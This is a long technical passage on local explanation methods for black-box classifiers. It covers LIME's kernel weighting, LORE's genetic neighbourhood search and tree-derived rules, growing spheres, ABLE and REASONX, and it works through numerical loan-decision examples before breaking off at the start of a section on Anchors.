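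Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for the default weights gives the coefficients that LIME approaches for this instance. They are 0.17 each for X1 and X2, 0.48 each for X3 and X4, and −0.03 for X6. The largest coefficients therefore belong to X3 and X4, which the model does not use for this instance. About 48% of the samples, counted by weight, have a positive X6, and for those samples the model adds X3 and X4. Their coefficients are also larger because their value, 0.9, lies in the top quarter and is further from the average than 0.2, the value of X1 and X2. The coefficient for X6, the switch, is close to zero, although making X6 positive would raise the output from 0.4 to 1.8.

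Amoukou and Brunel measured how often this sort of error occurs. Over 50 runs, they compared the two features that LIME ranked highest, excluding X6, with the two that the model had used. LIME was right 53% of the time. A global method that gives every instance the same ranking was right 50% of the time, which is also the rate expected from choosing two features from X1 to X4 at random.

The proposed alternative, R-LOCO, groups inputs for which similar features matter and measures importance within each group. It was right 97% of the time, but the test suits this method because the model consists of two such groups. On a more complicated model with four groups, R-LOCO fell to 67% and LIME to 44%.

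### When the weights are too small

Making the kernel much narrower does not solve the problem if the samples are still drawn in the same way. Tan and colleagues consider a picture with 20 superpixels, a width of 0.25 and D² equal to the number of missing superpixels. A typical sample lacks ten superpixels and has a weight of exp(−160), or about 10^−70. Even a sample that lacks only one has a weight of about 10^−7, and just two samples in 100,000 lack one or none.

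The regulariser then overwhelms the data. In a formula with a single part and no constant term, suppose the weighted samples alone would give the coefficient a, and let S be the total weight of the samples that contain the part. Ridge regression returns

a × S/(S + λ).

The default λ is 1. If 1,000 samples contain the part and each has a weight of 0.17, S is 170 and the penalty shrinks the coefficient by less than 1%. If each has a weight of 10^−7, S is 0.0001 and the coefficient is only a tiny fraction of a. The coefficients in the explanation are then all close to zero, and their order can change from run to run.

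Tan and colleagues observed both effects on 100 photographs. At a width of 0.25, the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the network's output. They also compared the top 20 superpixels from runs with different random seeds. Even with more than 2,000 samples per run, two lists shared only about 40% of the superpixels that appeared on either. Removing the distance weights made the lists more stable. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) likewise suggests that the regulariser may affect the coefficients when the kernel is narrow.

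The figure of 10^−70 assumes straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros, but the library's default for images is cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two lists. A sample with half its superpixels missing has a cosine distance of 0.29. At a width of 0.25, the paper's kernel gives it a weight of about 0.25, so the regulariser would not dominate the fit. It will dominate if a user switches to straight-line distance without also changing the width.

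### Sampling from the neighbourhood itself

*GLIME* addresses this by building the weights into the sampler. Instead of drawing a sample z with probability P(z) and giving it the weight π(z), a program can draw z with probability proportional to π(z)P(z) and count every sample equally. For a picture, this means keeping each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), which is 73% when the width σ is 1. Given enough samples, both procedures give the same explanation, but the second doesn't waste queries on samples with almost no weight. Tan and colleagues got stable lists from 200 to 400 samples.

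Some widths are still a poor choice. At a width of 0.25, the same formula removes a given superpixel about once in nine million draws. With 20 superpixels, only one sample in roughly 440,000 would differ from the original picture. A surrogate fitted to copies of one picture would be very stable, but it couldn't separate the effect of one superpixel from that of another.

Another version in *GLIME* adds Gaussian noise to the instance, so it needs no grey fill and the samples surround x. But it measures how the output responds to slight changes in a part rather than to the part's removal. LEMON (Collaris et al., 2023) also draws its samples directly from the intended region instead of reweighting a wider set.

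Direct sampling can correct the error in the model with the switch. Suppose a program adds bell-curve noise to the same instance, uses no brackets or weights, and fits a linear formula to many samples. The table shows the coefficients for three different standard deviations of the noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | X1 and X2 (each) | X3 and X4 (each) | X6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
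| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.53 |

With the narrowest noise, the formula recovers the sum that the model computes at this instance, but it barely reflects the switch because hardly any samples cross it. With a standard deviation of 0.3, about 16% of the samples lie on the other side of the switch, so X3 and X4 receive some credit, and X6 has the largest coefficient. The narrowest noise is better for explaining what produced the output of 0.4, but finding what could easily change that output requires samples that reach the switch.

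Someone must therefore still decide how local the explanation should be, which Poyiadzi and colleagues note depends on the application or the user. The noise level must also be chosen, because the radius does not determine it. Tan and colleagues found that explanations were most accurate at radii larger than the standard deviation of the noise used to fit them, and that the best radius differed between types of noise. Part of the reason is that distances crowd together, as described earlier. With d features, noise of standard deviation s puts most samples about s√d away from the instance, so noise of 0.1 on each of 100 features moves a typical sample a distance of 1.

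The choice of kernel width also affects explanations of real data. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 German credit records. They ran LIME on the remaining records with two kernel widths, the median distance between records and half that distance. About 20% of the coefficients changed sign between the two widths. For those features, whether a value appeared to count for or against an applicant depended on the kernel width.

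## Searching for neighbours on both sides of the decision boundary

LIME fits its formula to probabilities, so it can find a slope even when every sample gets the same decision. A rule learner such as LORE works from the decisions themselves, so it needs examples of both outcomes. Suppose a program generated 1,000 neighbours of the refused clerk and the bank's model refused them all. A tree fitted to those decisions would be a single leaf marked "refuse", with no conditions to turn into a rule. If the model approved ten of the neighbours, the same leaf would still be right for 99% of them, and adding a condition could improve the tree's accuracy only slightly.

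Sampling more widely would bring in approved applicants, but many of them would have little in common with the clerk. LORE instead runs two searches, one for approved neighbours and one for rejected ones.

### LORE's genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidates over several rounds, called generations. In each one it keeps the best candidates, mixes their features and makes random changes. Guidotti and colleagues run the algorithm once for neighbours with the same decision as x and once for neighbours with a different decision. Each run supplies half of the N neighbours:

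1. Fill the population with N/2 copies of x.
2. Select the candidates with the highest fitness, a score defined below.
3. Cross over some of them. The program picks two candidates and two features at random and swaps the values of those features.
4. Mutate some of them by replacing feature values with random draws from each feature's distribution. A 25-year-old who asks for 10,000 might become a 27-year-old who asks for 7,000.
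5. Query the black box about the new candidates, score them and return to step 2. After G generations, return the best candidates.

All the candidates are identical at first, so crossover has no effect until mutation creates differences. LORE doesn't assume access to the training data, and in the experiments the feature distributions came from the test records.

The search defaults to 1,000 neighbours, 10 generations, a crossover probability of 0.5 and a mutation probability of 0.2. On the German credit data, fitness levelled off after about ten generations. Two runs of 500 candidates over ten generations can take up to 10,000 queries, which is more than the number of neighbours in the final sample.

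The two fitness functions from 2018 are

fitness_same(z) = [b(z) = b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x]

fitness_other(z) = [b(z) ≠ b(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x],

where each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The distance d runs from 0 to 1 and combines two kinds of feature. If h of the m features are categories, such as job, then

d(x, z) = (h/m) × (share of categories that differ) + ((m − h)/m) × (normalised Euclidean distance between the numbers).

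The clerk's application has three fields, one of which, job, is categorical. Changing only the job gives a distance of 1/3. Changing age and income by a normalised distance of 0.15 gives 2/3 × 0.15 = 0.1. The table lists the scores for two candidates at that distance and for x itself.

| Candidate | Score in the same-decision run | Score in the other-decision run |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, distance 0.1 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
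| Approved, distance 0.1 | 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 + 0.9 − 0 = 1.9 |
| x itself | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 |

Any candidate with the wanted decision scores at least 1 and any other candidate scores less than 1, so the decision outweighs the distance. The last term stops the same-decision run from filling up with copies of x.

One weakness of the search for approvals is that, until a mutation produces one, the refused applicants most like the clerk score highest, so selection pulls the population back towards x. *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (2022) revises the method by replacing the yes-or-no test of the decision with l, the cosine distance between the black box's predicted probabilities for x and z. The program now minimises d + l in the same-decision run and d + (1 − l) in the other-decision run, and it excludes x itself.

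Suppose the model gives the clerk a refusal probability of 0.9. Candidate A, at distance 0.1, has a refusal probability of 0.6, while candidate B, at distance 0.05, still has 0.9. In the 2018 search for approvals, B ranks higher, with 0.95 to A's 0.90, because it is closer to the clerk. In the 2022 version, lower scores are better. A scores 0.1 + 1 − 0.11 = 0.99 and B scores 0.05 + 1 − 0 = 1.05, so A ranks higher and the search moves towards approval.

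But the decision no longer outweighs the distance. An approved candidate at distance 0.3 with a refusal probability of 0.45 scores 1.01 and ranks below A, which the bank still refuses. The group meant for approvals can therefore contain refusals. If the black box returns only decisions, l can only be 0 or 1, and the search again can't detect whether a candidate is getting closer to the decision boundary.

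In both versions, the other-decision half of the sample gathers near the boundary, while the same-decision half gathers around x. If the clerk is far from the boundary, this may leave a gap with no neighbours between the two halves. Suppose every refused neighbour earns less than 850 and every approved one more than 1,200. Any income threshold between those figures then separates the two groups perfectly, wherever the bank's real threshold lies.

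### How the genetic sampler compared with simpler ones

Guidotti and colleagues tested the genetic search against four simpler samplers. They used the compas records of criminal defendants, the german credit records and the adult dataset, which sorts 48,842 people by whether they earn more than $50,000. The black boxes were random forests, neural networks and support vector machines. For each sampler, the team fitted a tree to the neighbours and measured its hit rate and fidelity. The hit rate is how often the tree agreed with the black box about x. Fidelity, here an F1 score from 0 to 1, measures their agreement on the neighbours used to fit the tree.

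| Sampler | Hit rate | Fidelity on its own neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (LORE) | 0.962 | 0.993 |
| The 100 test records closest to x | 0.924 | 0.855 |
| Those records plus random inputs | 0.946 | 0.904 |
| The same, reduced to a selected subset | 0.916 | 0.869 |
| The same, with random oversampling | 0.968 | 0.965 |

Random oversampling repeats inputs with the rarer decision until both decisions are equally common. Its hit rate was 0.006 higher than the genetic search's, a gap too small to matter when the standard deviations are nearly 0.2. The genetic search scored best on fidelity, but fidelity was again measured on different inputs for each method. A tree can easily tell apart two tight, well-separated groups, so a high score may partly reflect an easy sample.

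Repeating existing inputs raised the hit rate from 0.946 to 0.968, so much of LORE's advantage over random sampling may come from balance rather than the genetic search. The library on PyPI's *LORE sa* page offers both genetic and random generation.

The genetic search had a clearer lead on another test, in which the team changed x just enough to satisfy the tree's rule for the opposite decision and then ran the black box on the result. The black box's decision matched the tree's in 59% of cases with the genetic search and in at most 50% with the other samplers.

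### Growing spheres and line searches

A program can also look for the boundary first and sample afterwards. *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2017) introduced growing spheres, a method that needs no data except x. After scaling all features to the same range, the program draws points evenly from a small ball around x. If the black box gives any of them a different decision from x, the program halves the radius and draws again, until all the points get the same decision as x. It then searches outwards in thin shells until it finds a point with a different decision. Finally, it resets that point's features to x's values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, for as long as the decision stays different.

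In one test, a random forest used 58 features to predict whether an online news article would get more than 1,400 shares. It predicted that an article called "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would not. Growing spheres found that changing two features would reverse this prediction. The least popular article that the White House article referred to would need 2,016 more shares, and the most popular articles with the same keywords would need 913 more on average. For 80% of the test articles, changing nine or fewer features was enough.

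The search's designers used shells 0.001 thick with 10,000 points in each, so reaching a boundary 0.1 away would take about a million queries.

The point it finds can serve as the centre of a neighbourhood. Laugel and colleagues sampled around this point in their comparison with LIME, because sampling around x does not guarantee examples of both decisions. On the news data, their local fidelity was 0.79, compared with 0.64 for LIME.

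Finding the boundary takes far fewer queries when some real records are available. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) draws a line from x to a record with a different decision and queries the midpoint. It then keeps the half of the line where the decision changes and repeats the process on that half. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length, so searching along lines to fifty records would take around 500 queries. The method keeps the crossing closest to x, generates points on both sides of it and fits a logistic regression, a linear formula for a yes-or-no outcome, to those points. The weights give the direction of the smallest change that would switch the decision.

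### Keeping neighbours close to the data

Rasouli and Yu's *EXPLAN* draws 3,000 inputs from the distribution of the training data and then moves them closer to x. It fits a random forest to the black box's answers and uses it to estimate what each feature contributes to each prediction. Where an input's value for a feature differs from x's but contributes about the same amount, *EXPLAN* replaces it with x's value. For example, if x is a 22-year-old applicant and being 28 contributes about the same as being 22, a generated applicant's age is changed from 28 to 22.

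The program next groups the inputs by the model's decision. It splits each group into two clusters and keeps the one more like x, repeating this for as long as the cluster has at least 250 members. To balance the two groups, it uses SMOTE, a technique that creates extra inputs at random points between existing ones. It then fits a decision tree.

On the three datasets from the LORE study, EXPLAN's trees agreed with the black box about x in at least 99% of cases, compared with 91% to 99.9% for LORE. Rasouli and Yu also checked the rules on real records near x. EXPLAN's rules were right for 90% to 97% of the records they covered and LORE's for 82% to 89%, depending on the dataset and black box. LORE had scored between 0.94 and 0.996 on its own generated neighbours.

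*Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations* (Jia, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) uses the shape of the data more directly. Records may have dozens of features and still vary in only a few independent ways near x. Doubling the radius around x doubles the number of records within it if they lie along a line, and quadruples the number if they lie on a flat sheet. This rate of growth defines the local intrinsic dimension, which is 1 for the line and 2 for the sheet. The method, LEAP, estimates the dimension from the records nearest to x, fits a flat surface of that dimension through them and draws 500 neighbours from the surface.

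Jia and colleagues replaced LIME's sampler with LEAP to explain decision trees, treating them as black boxes. The correct explanation was the set of features tested on the path that x follows through the tree. LEAP matched or beat random noise on all eleven real datasets. On the adult dataset, for example, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.64 for random noise. They also explained a spam filter's decisions by finding the word that counted most towards the opposite label. Adding that word ten times flipped the label for 95.4% of comments with LEAP and 87.3% with random noise.

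However, LEAP requires training data and does not search for the boundary, so a tree could still be fitted to neighbours that are all refusals. Jia and colleagues also tested a sampler that they attribute to Laugel's group, and it did worse than random noise on most datasets. But they centred its ball on x instead of on the boundary, so the result is weak evidence about the original method.

### ABLE's adversarial pairs

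ABLE, short for Adversarially Bracketed Local Explanation, closes the gap that a genetic search can leave around the boundary. It uses adversarial attacks, which are programs that look for a very small change that flips a model's decision. The method of Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, has three steps:

1. Draw 150 points around x by adding random noise, with none further than 0.2 from x after standardising the features.
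2. Attack each point until its decision flips, which gives a new point A. Then attack A until the decision flips back, which gives A′.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the 300 points.

For the clerk, A might be an applicant who earns 905 and gets the loan, and A′ one who earns 895 and doesn't. From each such pair, we know the boundary lies between two close values.

The team tried four attacks. Three of them, including PGD and FGSM, follow the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in each feature. The fourth, HopSkipJump, only queries the model.

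Khadka and colleagues explained three types of neural network on each of six datasets. They measured fidelity as R², which is 1 when the surrogate reproduces the network's probabilities exactly. They measured stability by adding slight noise to x and checking how much the lists of the five most important features overlapped, where 1 means identical lists. Besides LIME and GLIME, they tested CALIME, a version of LIME whose samples respect causal links between features. The table gives averages over the 18 networks.

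| Method | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ABLE with PGD | 0.906 | 0.915 |
| ABLE with FGSM | 0.880 | 0.932 |
| ABLE with HopSkipJump | 0.831 | 0.901 |
| CALIME | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| GLIME | 0.502 | 0.903 |
| LIME | 0.502 | 0.878 |

For 16 of the 18 networks, at least one version of ABLE had the highest fidelity. For one network trained on forest-cover data, ABLE with PGD scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026. One of the two exceptions was a network trained on the adult dataset, where LIME scored 0.946 and the best version of ABLE scored 0.874.

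As in the LORE study, the team measured fidelity on each method's own kind of neighbourhood. ABLE's formula had to match the network only within 0.2 of x, while LIME's had to match it across much more scattered samples. ABLE's higher fidelity (0.906, against 0.502 for LIME) therefore reflects both a better fit and an easier task. The stability test was the same for every method and showed only small differences. The version of ABLE that needs only queries was no more stable than GLIME.

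Khadka and colleagues say the FGSM version needs only 300 queries, compared with 5,000 for LIME. The figure of 300 includes only the points in the final fit, not the gradient calculations or the failed attempts, after which the program retries with a larger step. HopSkipJump took two to four seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

Jia and colleagues generated neighbours by moving x along the gradient, but the explanations were never better than those from neighbours generated with random noise. The gradient-based neighbours all lay in one direction from x, whereas ABLE starts from 150 different points and keeps the points on both sides of each boundary crossing.

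### What balancing costs

A balanced sample does not reflect how common each decision is near x. Suppose the bank refuses 95% of applicants like the clerk, and a program samples 500 refusals and 500 approvals. If one leaf of a tree fitted to this sample holds 90 approvals and 10 refusals, a rule that predicts approval there looks 90% reliable. To recover the real proportions, each approval needs a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each refusal a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The leaf then holds a weighted 9 approvals and 19 refusals, and the rule is right only 32% of the time. For a leaf with 90 refusals and 10 approvals, the same correction raises the accuracy of a rule that predicts refusal from 90% to 99.4%.

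With these proportions, the tree marks a leaf "approve" if more than 5% of the nearby applicants in it would get the loan. The distortion disappears if every leaf contains only one decision, but small trees often have mixed leaves. A user can correct the figures by reweighting, but needs an unbalanced sample to find out how common each decision is.

Balancing the sample also hides how secure a decision is. If 1,000 slightly altered applications are all refused, the clerk learns that small changes won't help. A sample that is half approvals doesn't show whether the clerk missed the threshold by 1 or by 1,000, unless the explanation also reports how far away the approvals were.

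A search for the nearest change of decision may also find only one part of the boundary. At the second bank from the section on occlusion, the clerk, who is 22 and earns 800, could get the loan either by earning more than 900 or by being over 25. Suppose incomes span 5,000 and ages span 50 years, and the program scales both ranges to 1. The income threshold is then 0.02 away and an age of 26 is 0.08 away, so growing spheres finds the boundary at the income threshold. A ball of radius 0.05 around that point doesn't reach the age limit, so a surrogate fitted there gives age no weight. If incomes spanned only 1,000, the income threshold would be 0.1 away, and the explanation would be about age instead.

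LORE's random mutations can find several routes to approval, but its fitness function favours the shortest, so the others may be lost. Rasouli and Yu measured how unevenly the features varied among the generated neighbours, on a scale where 0 means all features vary equally. On the german credit data, LORE scored about 2.3 and EXPLAN about 0.5. They concluded that LORE tends to build its neighbourhood by changing only a few features.

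## Reading rules from the paths of a decision tree

Once LORE has its neighbours and the black box's decisions about them, it fits a decision tree to them. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom is a series of conditions that ends in a decision, so a program can copy it out as a rule. The 2018 version of LORE builds the tree with C4.5 and the 2022 version with CART, two long-established algorithms.

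CART starts with all the neighbours in one group and tries every way of dividing them in two by a single condition, such as "aged 25 or under". It keeps the condition that leaves the new groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini index. For a group in which the black box refused a share p and approved the rest, the index is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²,

which is 0 if every neighbour got the same decision and 0.5 if the group is evenly split.

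Suppose there are 500 refused and 500 approved neighbours. Splitting them at age 25 gives a younger group with 400 refusals and 100 approvals, and an older group with 100 refusals and 400 approvals. Both groups have an index of 0.32. Splitting them by car ownership gives one group with 260 refusals and 240 approvals and another with the reverse, and both have an index of 0.499, so CART splits on age. It then splits each new group in the same way, until a group contains only one decision or is too small to split. The final groups are the leaves, and each leaf predicts the most common decision among its neighbours.

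CART's search for splits favours features with many possible thresholds, because they give it more chances to find a split that looks good (Mairhöfer, Krause et al., 2026, *Interpreting Random Forests*). CART can cut income in hundreds of places but car ownership in only one, so income is more likely to enter a rule by chance.

### The loan tree

LORE's designers illustrate the next step with a small tree for loan applications. In the 2022 version, the applicant is a man of 22 who earns 800 and has no car. His path tests age, sex and income and ends in a refusal, which gives the factual rule

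age ≤ 25, sex = male, income ≤ 900 → refuse.

The tree also predicts refusal for women aged 17 or under, and for people over 25 who earn at most 1,500 and have no car. Four other paths lead to a loan.

| Path to a loan | Conditions the applicant fails | Number failed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or under, male, income above 900 | income | 1 |
| Over 17 and up to 25, female | sex | 1 |
| Over 25, income at most 1,500, has a car | age, car | 2 |
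| Over 25, income above 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the fewest failed conditions and returns them as counterfactual rules. Here there are two, one requiring a higher income and the other a different sex. In the 2018 paper, Guidotti and colleagues used almost the same tree, with questions about the applicant's job instead of sex and car. Both counterfactual rules in that version are misprinted with the outcome "deny", although their paths lead to "grant".

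A regulator looking for discrimination would want to see a rule about sex, but such a rule doesn't help the applicant. The 2022 version therefore lets the user list features that can't change, or that can only rise or only fall. If sex is fixed, the program discards the path for women, leaving only the rule about income. It applies the constraints before it compares how many changes each path needs, so a path that needs two changes can still appear if no path with one change meets the constraints.

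LORE turns a rule into a concrete example by moving only the features that fail the rule's conditions, each just past its threshold. The applicant's counterfactual instance is a 22-year-old man with no car who earns slightly more than 900.

The count does not reflect the size of a change. An income threshold of 9,000 would count as one failed condition, just as a threshold of 900 does. On the German credit data, the counterfactual rules in the 2018 tests required 1.8 changes on average, and the factual rules had about 2.2 conditions.

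### When the rule holds only for the tree

Everyone who satisfies the factual rule reaches the same leaf, so the tree predicts refusal for all of them, but the bank's model may approve some. The 2022 version of LORE checks that the tree and the bank's model give the same decision for the applicant, and starts again if they don't, but this check doesn't cover anyone else who satisfies the rule.

In the 2018 tests, the tree agreed closely with the black box on generated neighbours that satisfied a factual rule, with a score of 0.959 out of 1. The score was 0.756 for neighbours that satisfied a counterfactual rule. Agreement was lowest for the counterfactual instances, at the mean of 59% mentioned earlier, so roughly two times in five, someone who made the suggested change would have got the same decision as before. The scores for counterfactual rules and instances also varied widely between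 cases, with standard deviations of about 0.4.

A gap between the refused and approved neighbours may be part of the reason. If the bank's real threshold is 950 and no neighbour earns between 900 and 950, the tree may set its threshold at 900. Its rule then classifies every neighbour correctly, but the bank will still refuse an applicant who raises his income to 901. LORE makes the smallest possible change, so it selects a point right beside the tree's boundary, where a small error in the threshold matters most.

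The 2022 version submits each counterfactual instance to the black box and withholds it if the decision doesn't change. Every example the applicant sees therefore gets a different decision, at least until the bank changes its model. But the rule behind a withheld example can still appear in the explanation. A failed example also doesn't show how much more the applicant's income would have to rise. Someone with query access could find out by trying higher incomes.

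### Conditions that a path does not need

A rule may be entirely correct and still include conditions that have no bearing on the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The model returns 1 if

(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)

is true. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), x3 and x4 are both 1, and that is enough to settle the answer. But a tree that tests the features in order has to get past x1 and x2 first. It produces the rule

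x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 → 1.

The condition x2 = 0 is unnecessary, and a reader could mistake it for a reason for the answer 1, even though setting x2 to 0 can never help produce that answer.

A program can shorten such a path without querying anything except the tree:

1. Remove one condition from the path.
2. Check every path that ends in a different decision. Each must still contradict at least one of the remaining conditions.
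3. If they all do, leave the condition out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat this for each of the other conditions.

The table lists the four paths to the answer 0 in this tree.

| Path to 0 | Conditions in the rule that contradict it |
|---|---|
| x1 = 0, x3 = 0 | x1 = 1, x3 = 1 |
| x1 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | x1 = 1, x4 = 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | x3 = 1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | x4 = 1 |

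The program can drop x1 = 1, because every path in the table also contradicts x3 = 1 or x4 = 1. It can also drop x2 = 0, which contradicts none of the paths. It must keep the other two conditions, because each is the only one left that contradicts one of the paths. These two form a minimal sufficient set, which guarantees the decision but no longer does so if any condition is removed. A set found this way isn't always the smallest possible, because the result can depend on the order in which the program tries the conditions.

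The loan tree has an unnecessary condition too. One of its counterfactual rules is that people over 25 who earn at most 1,500 and have a car get a loan. Everyone over 25 who earns more than 1,500 also gets a loan, so the income condition can be removed from the rule. If it is kept, an applicant might think that earning more would count against him.

Izza and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how many unnecessary conditions a path can contain. If the example has n features arranged in pairs, some inputs have a path with n conditions, of which two are sufficient. With 20 features, 18 of the 20 conditions would be unnecessary. Every node in the tree is needed, so pruning can't solve the problem without making the tree less accurate. A later paper, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022), proved that even the smallest possible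 tree for a function can have such paths, and that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without them.

The problem is also common in practice. Using two tree-building programs on public datasets, the 2020 study found that in a significant number of the trees, most paths contained unnecessary conditions. In some trees, these paths covered as much as 98% of all possible inputs. The 2022 study found such paths in trees printed in textbooks and survey papers, and in trees built by algorithms designed to minimize tree size. Shortening the paths took negligible time. LORE's local trees are small, and a rule with two conditions has less to trim, but the way LORE reads a path does not prevent the problem.

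Shortening a rule also makes it cover more inputs. The rule with four conditions covers one of the 16 possible inputs, and the rule with two covers four. Both are always right about the tree, but the shorter rule is riskier as a description of a black box because it extends into other leaves, where the tree may have had few neighbours to learn from. A program that shortens a surrogate's rules should therefore measure their precision again.

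### Reasons that a path leaves out

The conditions on a path guarantee the decision, but other sets of facts may guarantee it too, and these may include facts that the path never tests. The refused man could get a loan by changing his income, his sex, or both his age and whether he has a car. A set of facts that guarantees the refusal must rule out all three changes, so it must include his income, his sex, and either his age or his lack of a car.

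His path gives the version with age. The other version is

sex = male, income ≤ 900, car = no → refuse,

which holds at any age. It tells him something that his own path doesn't: if nothing else changes, waiting until he is 26 won't get him the loan. Izza and colleagues use this link between routes and reasons to list every minimal sufficient set in a tree.

Counterfactual rules can supply some of what a factual rule omits. One of the banks in the section on occlusion refuses anyone who is 25 or under or earns at most 900. Removing one field at a time gave both of the clerk's fields a score of zero. A tree that tests age first would give the factual rule "25 or under → refuse", which doesn't mention income. But its only path to a loan is "over 25, income above 900", so the clerk can see from the counterfactual rule that both age and income would have to change.

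### When the model is itself a tree or a forest

If the bank's own model is a decision tree that someone can inspect, explaining its decision requires no neighbours or surrogate. The applicant's path through the tree is how the model reached its decision. The rule read from that path holds for the model without exception, and so does any shortened version of it.

A random forest is harder to read because it combines the answers of many trees, often several hundred. An applicant follows one path in each tree, and some of those paths may end in the opposite decision to the forest's. inTrees collects paths from all the trees as rules, removes redundant conditions from them and arranges a selection of the rules in an ordered list. The first rule that fits an input supplies the answer. But inTrees selects rules by how well they predict the true outcomes in the training data, so the list may not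 reproduce the forest's predictions.

Mairhöfer and colleagues compared inTrees with eleven other methods of summarising a forest, using 11 simulated problems and 67 benchmark datasets. Nine of the twelve methods learn from the forest's predictions, as a surrogate does, while inTrees and two others use its trees directly. No method was best at everything. On the 39 classification datasets, inTrees had the best average rank for agreement with the forest, ahead of two kinds of tree fitted to the forest's predictions. SLIM, which fits a tree with a simple formula in each leaf, matched the forest most closely on 23 of the 28 datasets where the forest predicts a number.

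A summary could match the forest's predictions closely while using different features. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only two of 20 features. RuleFit, which learns from the forest's predictions, matched them best but used considerably different features from the forest. The method whose features were closest to the forest's selects the forest's most typical tree, and that tree tested most of the 18 irrelevant features. inTrees used only the two relevant features.

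The list from inTrees is the better explanation for someone studying the data. But it doesn't show that the forest also splits on irrelevant features, which matters to someone who wants to know how the forest makes its predictions.

The comparison is a limited guide to local explanations because the summaries describe whole forests instead of single decisions. The team also tested six of the methods only on the problems with numerical outcomes, and mostly used default settings.

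### Reasoning over paths with constraints

LORE's constraints apply to one feature at a time. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that accepts more general constraints. It translates each path in a decision tree into linear equations and inequalities, adds the user's constraints, and uses a constraint solver to find the combinations that can hold together. The tree can be the model under study or a surrogate for a black box.

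To use it on the loan tree, the refused man could require that his sex and income stay the same and that his age doesn't fall. Three of the four paths to a loan then drop out, and the answer is

age > 25, sex = male, income = 800, car = yes → grant.

The 2022 description of LORE requires a path's conditions to imply the constraint. Read literally, this test would reject a path with the condition "income at most 1,500" when the constraint is an income of exactly 800, because an income of at most 1,500 need not be 800. REASONX only requires the path and the constraint to be compatible.

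Constraints can also link features, for example when one field is another converted into a different currency. The user can leave some of the instance's values open to get an answer for a whole group of people. The tool can also search each path for the nearest input that gets the other decision, so the user sees several options instead of only the closest.

A REASONX query can cover two models at once, which is useful when a company retrains its model. State and colleagues split the adult dataset in half and trained a tree on each half, treating the second tree as a later version of the first. For one person, both trees changed their prediction to an income above $50,000 if capital gains passed a threshold, which was 5,095.5 in the first tree and 5,119 in the second. Raising capital gains to 5,100 would therefore have changed the first tree's prediction but not the second's. REASONX can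 return only the changes that satisfy both trees, although it can't account for a model that doesn't exist yet.

If the tree is a surrogate, REASONX can test a counterfactual rule against the black box more thoroughly than LORE does. By default, it draws 10,000 points evenly from the region that the rule describes and reports the share for which the black box gives the decision that the rule predicts. In one example from the adult data, that share was 99.8%. The test works only if the rule fixes every categorical feature, such as sex or type of employer, and sets limits on every numerical one. The sampling also ignores the links between features, so some points may describe people who are very unlikely to exist.

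In a comparison on the adult data, REASONX found much closer counterfactual examples than DiCE, a program that searches for several varied changes to an input. The average distance to the nearest example was 0.065 for REASONX, using a surrogate tree of depth 3, and between 0.82 and 1.04 for DiCE. However, REASONX looks for the nearest point across the surrogate's boundary, and the black box's boundary may be further away. DiCE also found an example for all 100 people tested, while REASONX found one for 96.

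On German credit records, the local surrogate trees agreed with the black box 95% of the time, but REASONX could produce a counterfactual rule for only 65% of the applicants. State and colleagues attribute such gaps to neighbourhoods that are too narrow to cross the decision boundary, so the tree has no path to a different decision.

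## Anchors: rules tested by sampling

LORE takes its rules from a tree that imitates the black box, so they can fail on the black box itself. Anchors builds rules one condition at a time and tests each candidate directly on the black box, without fitting a tree.

An anchor is a rule A that x satisfies and under which the black box almost always makes the same decision as it does for x, however the rest of the input changes. Its precision, prec(A) = P(b(z) = b(x) | z satisfies A), must be at least τ, usually 0.95, where z is a perturbed input drawn from a distribution D. Nobody can compute this precision exactly for an arbitrary black box, so Ribeiro and colleagues use samples to find rules for which P(prec(A) ≥ τ) is at least 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05 in their experiments. If several rules pass, they prefer the one with the highest coverage.

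How the program draws from D depends on the data. For a table, it keeps the fields named in the rule and copies the rest of the row from a real record. For a text, the 2018 paper replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For a photograph, it pastes another picture over the superpixels outside the rule. In one example, a system that answers questions about pictures was shown a dog and asked "What animal is featured in this picture?" The anchor for its answer, "dog", was the single word "What". The system also answered "dog" to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?"

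The two banks from the section on occlusion show which rules qualify as anchors. One refuses anyone who is 25 or under or earns at most 900, while the other refuses only people who meet both conditions, as the clerk does. We assume that 30% of applicants are 25 or under, 20% earn at most 900, and age and income are unrelated.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision if either condition is enough | Precision if both are needed |
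|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 25 or under | 0.30 | 1 | 0.20 |
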